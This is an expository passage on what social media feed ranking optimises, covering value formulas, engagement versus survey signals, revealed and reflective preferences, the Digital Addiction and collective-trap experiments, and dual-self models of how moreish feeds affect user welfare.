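# Revealed and reflective preferences as targets for feed ranking

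## The three things a feed can be ranked to serve

Feed ranking is the automatic selection and ordering of the posts or videos that a user sees on a service such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X or YouTube. These services have far more material than a person could look at, so their software gives each item a score and sorts by it. The score can represent what the user is likely to do, what the user would want on reflection, or what would make the user's life go better. A feed that does well by one of these measures may do badly by another.

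Most large platforms rank feeds mainly by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent watching. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) reported this in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop of academics and people from seven platforms.

### From candidate posts to a score

The details of feed ranking are trade secrets, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the outline in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaks. Software first removes posts that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then narrows the remainder, which may be millions of items, to about 500 candidates. Slower, more accurate models predict how the user would react to each candidate, a formula combines the predictions into one score, and the software sorts by score. Finally,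 the software adjusts the order so that no single author or topic fills the screen. Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), gives the same outline and the same figure of about 500 posts. Meta predicts, among other things, whether the user will scroll past a post and how long they will stay on an outside website after clicking a link.

The formula that combines the predictions is the value formula. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

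score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on seeing the post, and each w is a weight that the platform sets, which can be negative. The documentation that X released with its code in May 2026 lists fifteen predicted actions and gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. Platforms also add terms unrelated to the user's reaction, such as a penalty for probable spam, and Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

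Engineers train the prediction models on past records and judge them by accuracy, but the weights and the choice of what to predict determine what the feed is for. Outsiders rarely see the weights. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 from the finished timeline back to its sources. X gathered about 1,700 candidates, and a model outside the release predicted 15 kinds of engagement for each. The published code had places for 30 weights, all set to zero by default because X supplies the real values from elsewhere. An auditor could therefore see which reactions X predicted but not how it weighted them.

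Even the full formula would only partly show what a feed maximises. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something, and the value formula is the lowest. At the second level are the measures the platform uses to decide whether a change to the feed goes live, usually after a test of one or two weeks. At the third are the measures by which a team judges its work over 6 to 12 months, against a group of users who never received the changes. At the top are company goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. A platform could put users' survey answers into its formula and still reject every change that lowers clicks during a two-week test.

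### Clicks, watch time and survey answers

YouTube's history shows why platforms kept changing what they predict. In 2008 it ranked videos by overall popularity, which gave everybody much the same page. Later it ranked them by clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* likened this to recommending television programmes by how many people flipped past them while channel surfing. Ranking by clicks rewards a promising title and thumbnail whether or not the video lives up to them, so in 2012 the company switched its recommendations to watch time. It reasoned, in a note to video makers that year, that if people watched more, they were happier with what they had found.

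Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, and the company accepted the loss, according to a later YouTube blog post by Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on the recommendation system for over a decade. But watch time was also a flawed measure. Goodrow recalled staying up late watching random videos when he could have spent those hours learning a language. YouTube now asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only four- and five-star viewing as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given.

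Facebook took a similar approach. In 2016 it had more than a thousand people rate their feeds every day because likes and clicks do not always show what people find meaningful, as Zhang and Chen (2016) conceded in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*. In 2019 it began asking users, "Is this post worth your time?" In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021) describes this question as an input to the order of the feed. By 2021 the company's stated goal was "long-term value" to the user, which it measured by asking people, according to Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021).

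The newest step concerns Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company now predicts how users would answer a survey question about how well a video matches their interests, and includes that prediction in the final value formula. Of the videos that its earlier rules of thumb identified as matching a user's interests, only 48.3 per cent did so according to the users themselves.

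In each of these cases, the formula still used behaviour and added survey answers as one more term. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop said they were already using such surveys, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that predicting a survey answer is no different in principle from predicting a click. But survey data is scarcer, because every visit leaves a record of behaviour, while only a small fraction of users ever see a survey question.

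### Behaviour, reflection and wellbeing

A *revealed preference* is a preference inferred from what a person does. The idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 that a theory of demand could do without claims about what goes on in a consumer's head. If a shopper buys tea when they could also have afforded coffee, the purchase reveals a preference for tea, and a consistent shopper will not buy coffee on another day when the same tea is affordable. Ranking by engagement applies this reasoning to the feed by inferring that a user wanted a video if they kept watching when they could have scrolled on. The inference is weaker for a feed because a shopper compares two products on a shelf, while a feed user decides whether to stop something that has already started, often without knowing what would come next.

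A *reflective preference* is what a person would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view. In 1977 the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are those that show in behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion. True preferences are those people would have with full information, careful reasoning and a calm state of mind. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had described second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or to act on. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The two accounts differ because Harsanyi's corrects mistakes, while Frankfurt's addict need not be mistaken about anything. Similarly, someone may know exactly what the next clip will be like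 and watch it anyway, while wishing they weren't drawn to it.

No one can observe a reflective preference directly. A platform can collect a *stated preference*, the answer a person gives when asked, but the two may differ. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 per cent to 26, although the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). Mosseri was speaking while Australia considered forcing platforms to offer such a feed, so he had a reason to stress the drawbacks. But if the drop in satisfaction is real, some of the 46 per cent may be endorsing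 a feed without knowing that they would not enjoy it. People also often have no settled wish that they could report on demand, and work one out only gradually, as they notice what they have been watching, according to *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a paper on a tool that prompts people to reflect while they browse.

*Wellbeing* is how well a person's life goes, and researchers measure it with scales for mood, life satisfaction or mental health. It can be a separate target from what people want on reflection, because getting what you want may not make your life better. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose you meet a stranger with a serious illness and strongly hope for a cure. Years later the stranger recovers, but you never hear of it. Your wish has come true, but your life is no better for it. On a hedonist view, what counts is how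 life feels from the inside. On what Parfit called an objective-list view, things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Harsanyi would have resisted separating wellbeing from preferences, since he thought a person's good consisted in the satisfaction of their true preferences. If Harsanyi is right, a wellbeing scale can be used to check whether the platform has read people's considered wishes correctly. If the hedonist is right, the scale comes closer to measuring what matters, and people's wishes are only evidence of it.

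Each of these targets concerns the user alone. Goodrow's post mentions that some viewers might be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend them. Whichever target a platform chooses, it still needs the moderation stage and extra terms in the formula to handle harm to other people or to public debate.

### Three videos

Suppose that a feed has three candidates for one user, and that its models have produced two predictions about each.

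| Video | Chance that the user finishes it | Chance that the user calls it worth the time |
|---|---|---|
| A, an argument | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, a cooking lesson | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C, a friend's news | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Sorting by behaviour gives A, B, C. Sorting by the survey gives B, C, A. The lesson (B) ranks above the friend's news (C) in both, so the two orders differ only in where the argument (A) goes. A value formula that gave the two predictions equal weight would score B at 0.55, C at 0.45 and A at 0.40, which is the survey's order.

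The behavioural column also depends on which behaviour the platform counts. Suppose the argument lasts two minutes and the lesson ten. Showing the argument yields at most two minutes of watch time, while showing the lesson yields at least four on average, because the user finishes it four times in ten. Ranking by expected watch time therefore puts the lesson (B) before the argument (A), without the platform having to ask users anything. A better behavioural measure can remove some apparent conflicts between behaviour and reflection in this way, but others remain. If the argument lasted an hour, for example, watch time would put it first by a wide margin.

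Neither column ranks the videos by their effect on wellbeing. Each prediction concerns a single video, while wellbeing depends on weeks of viewing and on what the viewing displaces, such as sleep, work or an evening with friends. The friend's news might lead to a phone call, or it might leave the user feeling that everyone else is doing better. The user might consider the lesson worth the time even if it makes no difference to their life-satisfaction score a month later. To measure these effects, a platform would have to randomly assign users to feeds with more of A, B or C and compare their wellbeing afterwards. Ranking changes usually affect such measures so little that only very large experiments can detect the difference.

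### Greed and misreading

Critics of engagement ranking often conflate two complaints: that platforms put profit before users, and that even a well-intentioned platform would misread its users because it assumes that what they do is what they want.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) separate misreading users from greed by assuming a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling would have been right if the bowl had held salad. Their mathematical model of a user with conflicting preferences shows that a benevolent platform can do harm in this way. The model is not evidence that any actual platform is benevolent, and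 they do not present it as such.

YouTube's 2012 note gives some support to both complaints. In it, YouTube took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers, which is the host's inference, and also said that longer viewing would bring in more revenue. When both motives favour the same decision, the company's behaviour cannot show which one led to it. A company driven by profit also need not simply pursue clicks. In *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay separate from the workshop paper, Cunningham writes that platform leaders care most about long-run retention, or whether users keep coming back, and would generally give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention. Retention is a commercial goal and still a form of behaviour, but a user who returns the next day has at least had a chance to think.

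The complaints call for different remedies. Better measurement can correct a misreading of what users want, but it does nothing about greed. If a rule removed the profit motive, a public-service platform that ranked by watch time would still show people more of what they wish they watched less. What a company knows also matters. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018, in a passage quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. A company that has seen this in its own data can no longer call it an honest mistake if it keeps rewarding that engagement. A company that has never looked is harder to judge, since it may benefit from not knowing.

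### The decisions, in order

Choosing a target, or judging someone else's choice, involves a series of decisions. Their order matters because an early answer can make later work unnecessary.

1. Do behaviour and considered wishes differ for the users of this feed? If they do not, ranking by behaviour serves both, and there is little left to fix on this score.
2. If they differ, what produces the gap? Impatience, habit and ignorance of what comes next can leave similar traces in the data and need different remedies.
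3. Does the ranking make the gap wider? That takes a comparison with some other feed, such as a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first.
4. What should the platform ask its users, and when?
5. How much should the answers count against clicks and watch time in the value formula?
6. Is wellbeing worth measuring separately, given the size and length of the experiments it takes?
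7. Has the feed changed what its users want? If so, a later survey may partly record the feed's own influence.
8. What entitles a platform or a regulator to give people less of what they click on, for their own good?
9. Who has the final say when the answers conflict: the user, the company, a regulator or a court?

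## Testing whether people use feeds more than they want to

Many people say they would like to spend less time on social media. Of the 526 university students in *Social media and functional deterioration*, 56.7 per cent wanted to cut their time on it, and about another third wanted to cut both the time and the number of networks they used. But a survey answer does not show whether people would act on the wish if they could. Economists use a stricter test, which compares what people choose for themselves in advance with what they later do.

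### Plans made the day before

Present bias means giving extra weight to rewards available now, which leads people to break plans they made earlier. Suppose an hour of scrolling at bedtime gives a user enjoyment worth 10 and tiredness worth −12 the next day, and the user counts anything in the future at 0.7 of its value. The day before, both are in the future, so the enjoyment counts as 7 and the tiredness as −8.4, and the user plans to go to sleep. At bedtime the enjoyment counts as the full 10 while the tiredness still counts as −8.4, so the user scrolls.

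The reversal happens only when the tiredness counts for between 10 and about 14.3. If it counted for 9, the user would plan to scroll and would do so. If it counted for 15, it would weigh 10.5 at bedtime, and the user would put the phone down as planned. Heavy use alone therefore doesn't prove that people use a feed more than they want to, because an hour of scrolling looks the same in a platform's logs whether or not the user meant to do it.

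People who know they do this may want a commitment device, something that makes it harder to depart from a plan, such as an app that locks another app after half an hour. People who don't know it will underestimate how much they will scroll. An ordinary change of mind should produce neither result. Surprises such as a dull evening or a friend's wedding photographs can push use up or down, so forecasts should be about right on average, and people who expect surprises would rather stay free to respond to them.

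### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for both signs in American adults aged 18 to 64. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal that the study was about phones or social media. Participants installed an Android app, Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The analysis covers the 1,933 people who stayed until the study ended in July 2020, and focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six, and 42 per cent thought they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else thought they used them too much, and on average wanted to cut down by 34 per cent.

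A random quarter of participants learned three weeks in advance that, over a three-week period, they would receive $50 for every hour by which they reduced their average daily use of the six apps, up to $150. That comes to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. During the paid weeks their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, compared with people who had no such offer. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something today raises the demand for it later, and using it less lowers that demand.

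Participants predicted that the effect would outlast the payments, and roughly by how much, but they hardly acted on this. Someone who took habit into account would have started cutting down as soon as they heard about the payments, to make the paid weeks easier. Under the economists' model, that early cut should have been about 16 minutes a day, but the measured cut was about 2 minutes.

Habit formation does not show that anyone is making a mistake, since practising the guitar also makes a person want to play more later. The evidence of a self-control problem comes from a second treatment, which Allcott and colleagues assigned independently of the first. It let 60 per cent of participants set a daily limit for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app. A further random draw determined whether the user could then extend the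 limit immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89 per cent at some point set limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks, and the reduction was still 19 minutes in the final week. About half the time saved went to other apps on the phone. When the economists offered to buy the limits back for three weeks, participants gave up $4.20 on average to keep them.

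The other sign was that participants with neither payments nor limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. They did so even though each survey had just reminded them of their recent use and an accurate forecast could earn them money. They seem to have known about most, but not all, of the problem.

### From 22 minutes a day to 31 per cent

The paper's best-known figure is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. This is an estimate from a model rather than a direct observation. In the model, people value use at its true worth when they plan ahead, but in the moment they choose as if each hour were worth an extra sum, which the economists call temptation. Their method differs from the example with the 0.7 weight but gives similar predictions. They calculate the 31 per cent in four steps.

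1. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar per hour changes use by about 22 minutes.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. If they removed all temptation, temptation must have been worth about $1.09 an hour, since a charge of that size would have had the same effect.
3. The lasting effect of the payments gives the strength of habit. An extra minute a day during one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in total if the series continues.
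4. The added minutes strengthen the habit as well, so in the long run the direct effect grows:

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day, and 48 ÷ 153 ≈ 31 per cent.

Habit thus accounts for half of the estimate, and this half has the weakest support. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown each week as old habits faded, but it shrank a little. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that habit may respond differently to limits than to prices, or that people's motivation to keep using the limits wore off. An auditor can treat 16 per cent as a measurement and 31 per cent as an extrapolation from it.

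Other assumptions push the figure in both directions. Assuming that limits remove all temptation makes it too low, because many participants could extend their limits and did. Most of the paper's alternative calculations give larger effects, as does reweighting the sample to resemble the American population. On the other hand, the surveys led participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and a limit feature left in a settings menu would probably have had a smaller effect. The model also assumes that demand changes linearly with price, and it leaves out any effect that one person's use has on another's. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 per cent of participants said they were using their phones more than before, though their answers gave no clear sign that self-control had got worse.

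The figure also includes web browsing, which is mostly not feed use, and excludes TikTok, which was not among the six apps. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) acknowledge that short videos have spread across the platforms since 2020 and may have changed how much people overuse those platforms. The study's participants were 34 years old on average. The results were similar for those under 30, but they can't be generalized to children.

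The brief also stresses that self-control problems affect people unequally. They add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants (26 per cent in the earlier paper) and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Allcott and colleagues therefore favour tools that people can choose for themselves over one rule for everyone. They suggest that regulators could require platforms or phone makers to prompt users to set limits, or to supply default limits that users can change. Only 5 per cent of the original sample already used an app to restrict their phone use, which seems at odds with the enthusiasm for limits during the experiment. The brief attributes this partly to the existing tools being in settings menus, where few people find them, and notes that users can immediately override most built-in limits.

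People can overuse apps and still be better off with them than without them. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. It compares this with estimates that single platforms provide their American users with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. But those estimates depend on asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. Cutting down had a modest effect on mood, and wellbeing needs to be tested in separate experiments.

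### The collective trap

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) changed that last condition in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students the least they would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would draw an offer at random, and that anyone whose minimum was below the offer could be invited to quit for that amount. Students who overstated their minimum could therefore only lose an offer they would have accepted. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

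| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to quit when the researchers have asked all other participants to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for all participants at their university, themselves included, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

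The first and third rows are consistent because they compare life on TikTok with different alternatives. If a campus without TikTok has a value of zero, using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24 to the average user, who would pay $24 for a campus without it. The same user would need $55 to quit while others stayed, so being the only person without TikTok is worth $55 less, or −$79. Non-users were asked a similar question directly, and on average they would pay $65 for the others to quit, which is fairly close to $79. When everyone else is on TikTok, joining is the sensible decision because using it is worth −$24 and staying off it is worth −$79.

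This breaks the link between choice and welfare without any failure of self-control. The user in the bedtime example makes one choice in advance and another in the moment. The student makes the same choice at both times, predicts it correctly and would gain nothing from a time limit, because it would only leave them out of what their friends were doing. People usually infer from a product's popularity that its users are glad it exists, but the student's behaviour reveals only that they prefer using TikTok to being the only one off it. Tea is different, because one shopper buying it does not make a neighbour who drinks none worse off.

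The students' explanations fit this account. *Product market traps in social media*, a brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that among users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5 per cent wanted a world without map apps, which makes it less likely that the students simply disliked technology or misread the questions.

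The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The average Instagram user would pay $6 for everyone to quit, but the median user would have to be paid about $10 to accept this, so a small majority were content for the app to stay. In the experiment, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, yet only 33 per cent said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. The gap may exist because wanting a month's break along with one's classmates is a weaker wish than wanting the app never to have existed.

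The participants were also self-selected, as only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39 per cent wanted a world without the app, compared with 57 per cent of those who accepted, so the average price for the whole student body would probably be less unfavourable to the app. The mass shutdown never happened because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university, although participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of its going ahead at about 45 per cent.

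Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) published the study in the *American Economic Review* that December, with the conclusion unchanged. Press coverage still includes other figures. For example, UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) uses an earlier draft's figures of $59 to leave TikTok and $28 to have it shut down for everyone. The article also describes theoretical work in which a platform gains by intensifying the competition for likes and followers, because the pressure enlarges the network while harming its users. Such a platform can raise demand by making it worse not to use it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite TikTok hiding comments and X hiding full threads from people without accounts, and they suggest that notifications may steer users towards what they most fear missing.

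A later study, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates who agreed as a group to limit their TikTok and Instagram use to one hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they gave up, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier experiments where people quit individually, between 9 and 41 per cent of the time shifted to other social apps. The group challenge had no control group, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who leave one feed together may move to another together. The data came from Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Leonardo Bursztyn founded and runs Nomo, and Matthew Gentzkow, who also co-wrote "Digital Addiction", holds equity in it. The study is a follow-up on a different question and does not repeat the original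 measurement.

The second row of the table shows that students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when they expected many of their peers to go. The average student would therefore want to stay even if everyone else quit, so an agreement to quit together would need some way to hold people to it. Allcott and colleagues note that present bias and social pressure can also reinforce each other, because one person's overuse makes it harder for friends to stay away, and the friends then form habits too.

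### Is it addiction?

"Digital Addiction" defines addiction as economists do, as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Someone who means to spend 100 minutes a day on Instagram but regularly spends 116 out of habit would qualify, though a psychiatrist might not diagnose a disorder. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The difference between the definitions matters now that thousands of lawsuits accuse platforms of addictive design.

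The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think the word "addiction" does harm. Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) reports that 18 per cent of the 380 American Instagram users they surveyed agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, while only 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Over three years, they counted 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 users, those they prompted to think of their own use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. Anderson argues in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that thinking of social media use as a habit helps people make better choices.

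Other researchers report far higher rates. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* reports that about 24 per cent of users are addicted. *Social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis whose estimates ranged from 0 to 82 per cent and averaged 5, 13 or 25 per cent depending on how strict the criteria were. A prevalence figure is close to useless without its criteria, so a court or regulator should ask for them first.

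None of this refutes the experiment, which didn't rely on a diagnosis. Even if only 2 per cent of users are at clinical risk, a much larger share could still be scrolling for longer than they planned. But Anderson and Wood's finding weakens the evidence from surveys that ask people whether they feel addicted or have lost control, because their answers may partly reflect what they have read in the news.

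Their argument also raises the question of what the time limits measured. *Media mastery and digital devices* explains that a habit, to psychologists, is something a person does automatically in response to a cue, and that it can take up a lot of time without dependency or addiction. Someone who opens Instagram at every bus stop may be barely aware of doing it, rather than giving in to temptation. A limit would cut that person's use just as it would cut the use of someone fighting an urge, and the model would count both as temptation. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the persistence they found comes from cues, from learning or from friendships that people keep up online. The random delays, which the economists are now analysing with two colleagues, may help to separate these explanations. If a two-minute wait makes most people put the phone down, their use probably came from inattention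 or a passing urge, and neither requires a hard lock.

### A truer wish, or guilt?

Comparing people's plans with their actions can show that the two differ, but not which should take priority. People may set limits because they feel they should disapprove of their phone use, then reasonably ignore those limits when a friend sends something funny. The data are consistent with this explanation. Applied to participants' earlier behaviour, the limits they chose would have cut use by 53 minutes a day across all their apps. Use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes, chiefly because people kept extending the limits.

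A related objection is that people accept commitment devices to please researchers or because they choose carelessly. Allcott and colleagues argue that this might explain a single decision to accept an unfamiliar contract, but is less likely to explain limits that people set repeatedly and kept for 12 weeks. They also measured demand for self-control by asking how much participants valued the payment scheme compared with a fixed sum, which gave a larger estimate. People who valued one form of restraint tended to value the other, and to have said at the start that they wanted to cut down.

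Participants might have paid $4.20 out of guilt. Their views after living with the limits are more persuasive. They reported a smaller gap between their actual and ideal use, and were more likely than the control group to say that their phones made their lives better. The same social disapproval could bias these self-reports. But a wish that people still hold after weeks of experience is better evidence of a reflective preference than one they express before trying to act on it.

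### Minutes and posts

The largest gap in this evidence for feed ranking is that Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what the user was looking at. A person who wants to spend 30 minutes on Instagram and spends 60 may be happy with the order of the posts and just want to stop sooner. Another may want to remove only the arguments and keep all the time spent on news from friends. Both would set the same limit. A platform could bring both of them down to 30 minutes by filling the feed with dull posts, but neither would want that.

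Allcott and colleagues propose a distinction that could extend the test from time spent to design features. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if people would choose in advance to have more of it. Both kinds of feature increase time spent, so that measure can't distinguish them. In their brief, they call for more research on the difference.

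A platform could apply this to ranking by asking users each morning to choose between two orderings of that evening's feed, and assigning the ordering at random often enough to see how they behave under each. If people choose one ordering in the morning but watch longer under the other, the conflict is about which posts come first. If they have no preference between the orderings but still set a time limit, the conflict is about when to stop, and changing the weights in the value formula may not help much.

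## Modelling a user whose impulses and judgement conflict

To predict how a ranking change will affect someone who plans one thing and does another, an engineer needs a model of how impulse and judgement together determine what that person does. Economists developed several such models for problems like saving and dieting, and computer scientists have since adapted them to feeds.

### Planners, doers and temptation

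In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Thaler and Shefrin (1977) modelled a person as an organisation with a planner, who cares about the whole of life, and a doer, who cares only about the present. The planner's problem resembles that of a firm's owner whose employee has other aims, so they could apply the economic theory of that relationship. *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017), published when Thaler won the economics prize, describes the planner and doer as an early example of the two-system models now common in psychology and neuroscience.

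Impulse and judgement are less opposed in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004), which models a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which acts in one period only. All the selves enjoy the same things in the present and differ only in whether they care about the future. The long-run self can restrain a short-run self, but restraint makes the present less enjoyable, so it isn't always worthwhile. Restraint can reduce enjoyment more when the person's mind is busy with something else, which fits experiments in which mental load made temptations harder to resist.

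Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without a second self. Their example is a person who decides in the morning where to have lunch. Suppose this person values a vegetarian meal at 5 and a hamburger at 2, and that at lunchtime the hamburger will also exert a pull of 2, while the vegetarian meal exerts none. At lunch the person picks the option with the highest value plus pull. The value of the whole menu is that total minus the strongest pull on the menu:

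- A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 5.
- On a menu with both, the vegetarian meal totals 5 and the hamburger 4. The person picks the vegetarian meal, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3.
- A menu with only the hamburger is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

The person resists the hamburger but is still worse off because it was on the menu. The lost 2 is the cost of self-control. If the pull were 4, the hamburger would total 6, the person would give in, and the menu would be worth 2. A planner who cares only about the outcome has no reason to remove a temptation they expect to resist, but the person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model does. By the same reasoning, a user who leaves an app unopened all evening may be worse off for having it on their phone, and the platform's logs would not record that loss.

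### A session in two phases

Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared a platform to the host refilling a bowl of potato chips, built a dual-self model specifically for feeds. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self looks ahead. Four quantities describe the feed and the user:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is interested.
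- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is moreishness, the chance that an item makes the user take one more without deciding to.

If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self tends to behave.

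A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). Each item contributes *v* − *W*.

The second phase begins when the reflective self has had enough. The user can leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self, so there is one extra item with probability *p*, another with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). These items bring the reflective self nothing and still cost *W* each. Adding the phases gives:

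expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, the user stays away, and both are zero.

Let *W* be 1 and *v* be 1.5, so that a wanted item is worth half a unit more than the alternative.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
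| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Both 14-item feeds lengthen the average session by 40 per cent compared with the original, but one cuts the user's utility from 5 to 1 while the other raises it to 7. A platform that tested each change by measuring average session length would judge them equally successful.

The spread of session lengths does not generally distinguish the two kinds of feed, although it does in this example, where the standard deviation is about 10.5 items for the moreish feed and 13.5 for the other. A session is the sum of two random phases, and swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. If *v* is 3, a feed with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8 gives a utility of 16, while one with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9 gives 1, and an analyst could not distinguish them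 using session lengths alone. The formula for session length also does not include *v*, so as long as people keep coming, a platform could double the value of every item without making sessions any longer.

### Why longer sessions can leave the user with nothing

Suppose the platform can change only moreishness, *p*. Raising *p* lengthens the session, and each added item lowers the user's utility by *W*. A platform that measures only session length will keep raising *p* until utility reaches zero and the user is about to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens for any values of *q*, *v* and *W*, provided the user wanted to visit at the start. In the platform's data, engagement climbs steadily and then the user abruptly quits.

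Real users have different alternatives to the feed, so they would not all quit at once. Those with the best alternatives would leave first, and average session length among those who stayed could keep rising. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest counting visitors as well as minutes. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a sign of moreishness.

The floor at zero depends on users estimating *p* accurately. At *p* = 0.85 the true utility is about −0.7, but a user who believes that *p* is 0.8 expects a utility of 1 and opens the app. People who underestimate their own use, as participants in "Digital Addiction" did, may well be below the floor. A utility of zero also means only that a visit is as good as the available alternative, which is itself poor in the collective trap around TikTok.

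### When engagement is a good guide

A platform influences *p*, *q* and *v* only indirectly, by changing features it can observe, such as topic or length. It can't see how these changes affect the three parameters. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach the *content manifold*. Whether maximising engagement helps users depends on the shape of this set.

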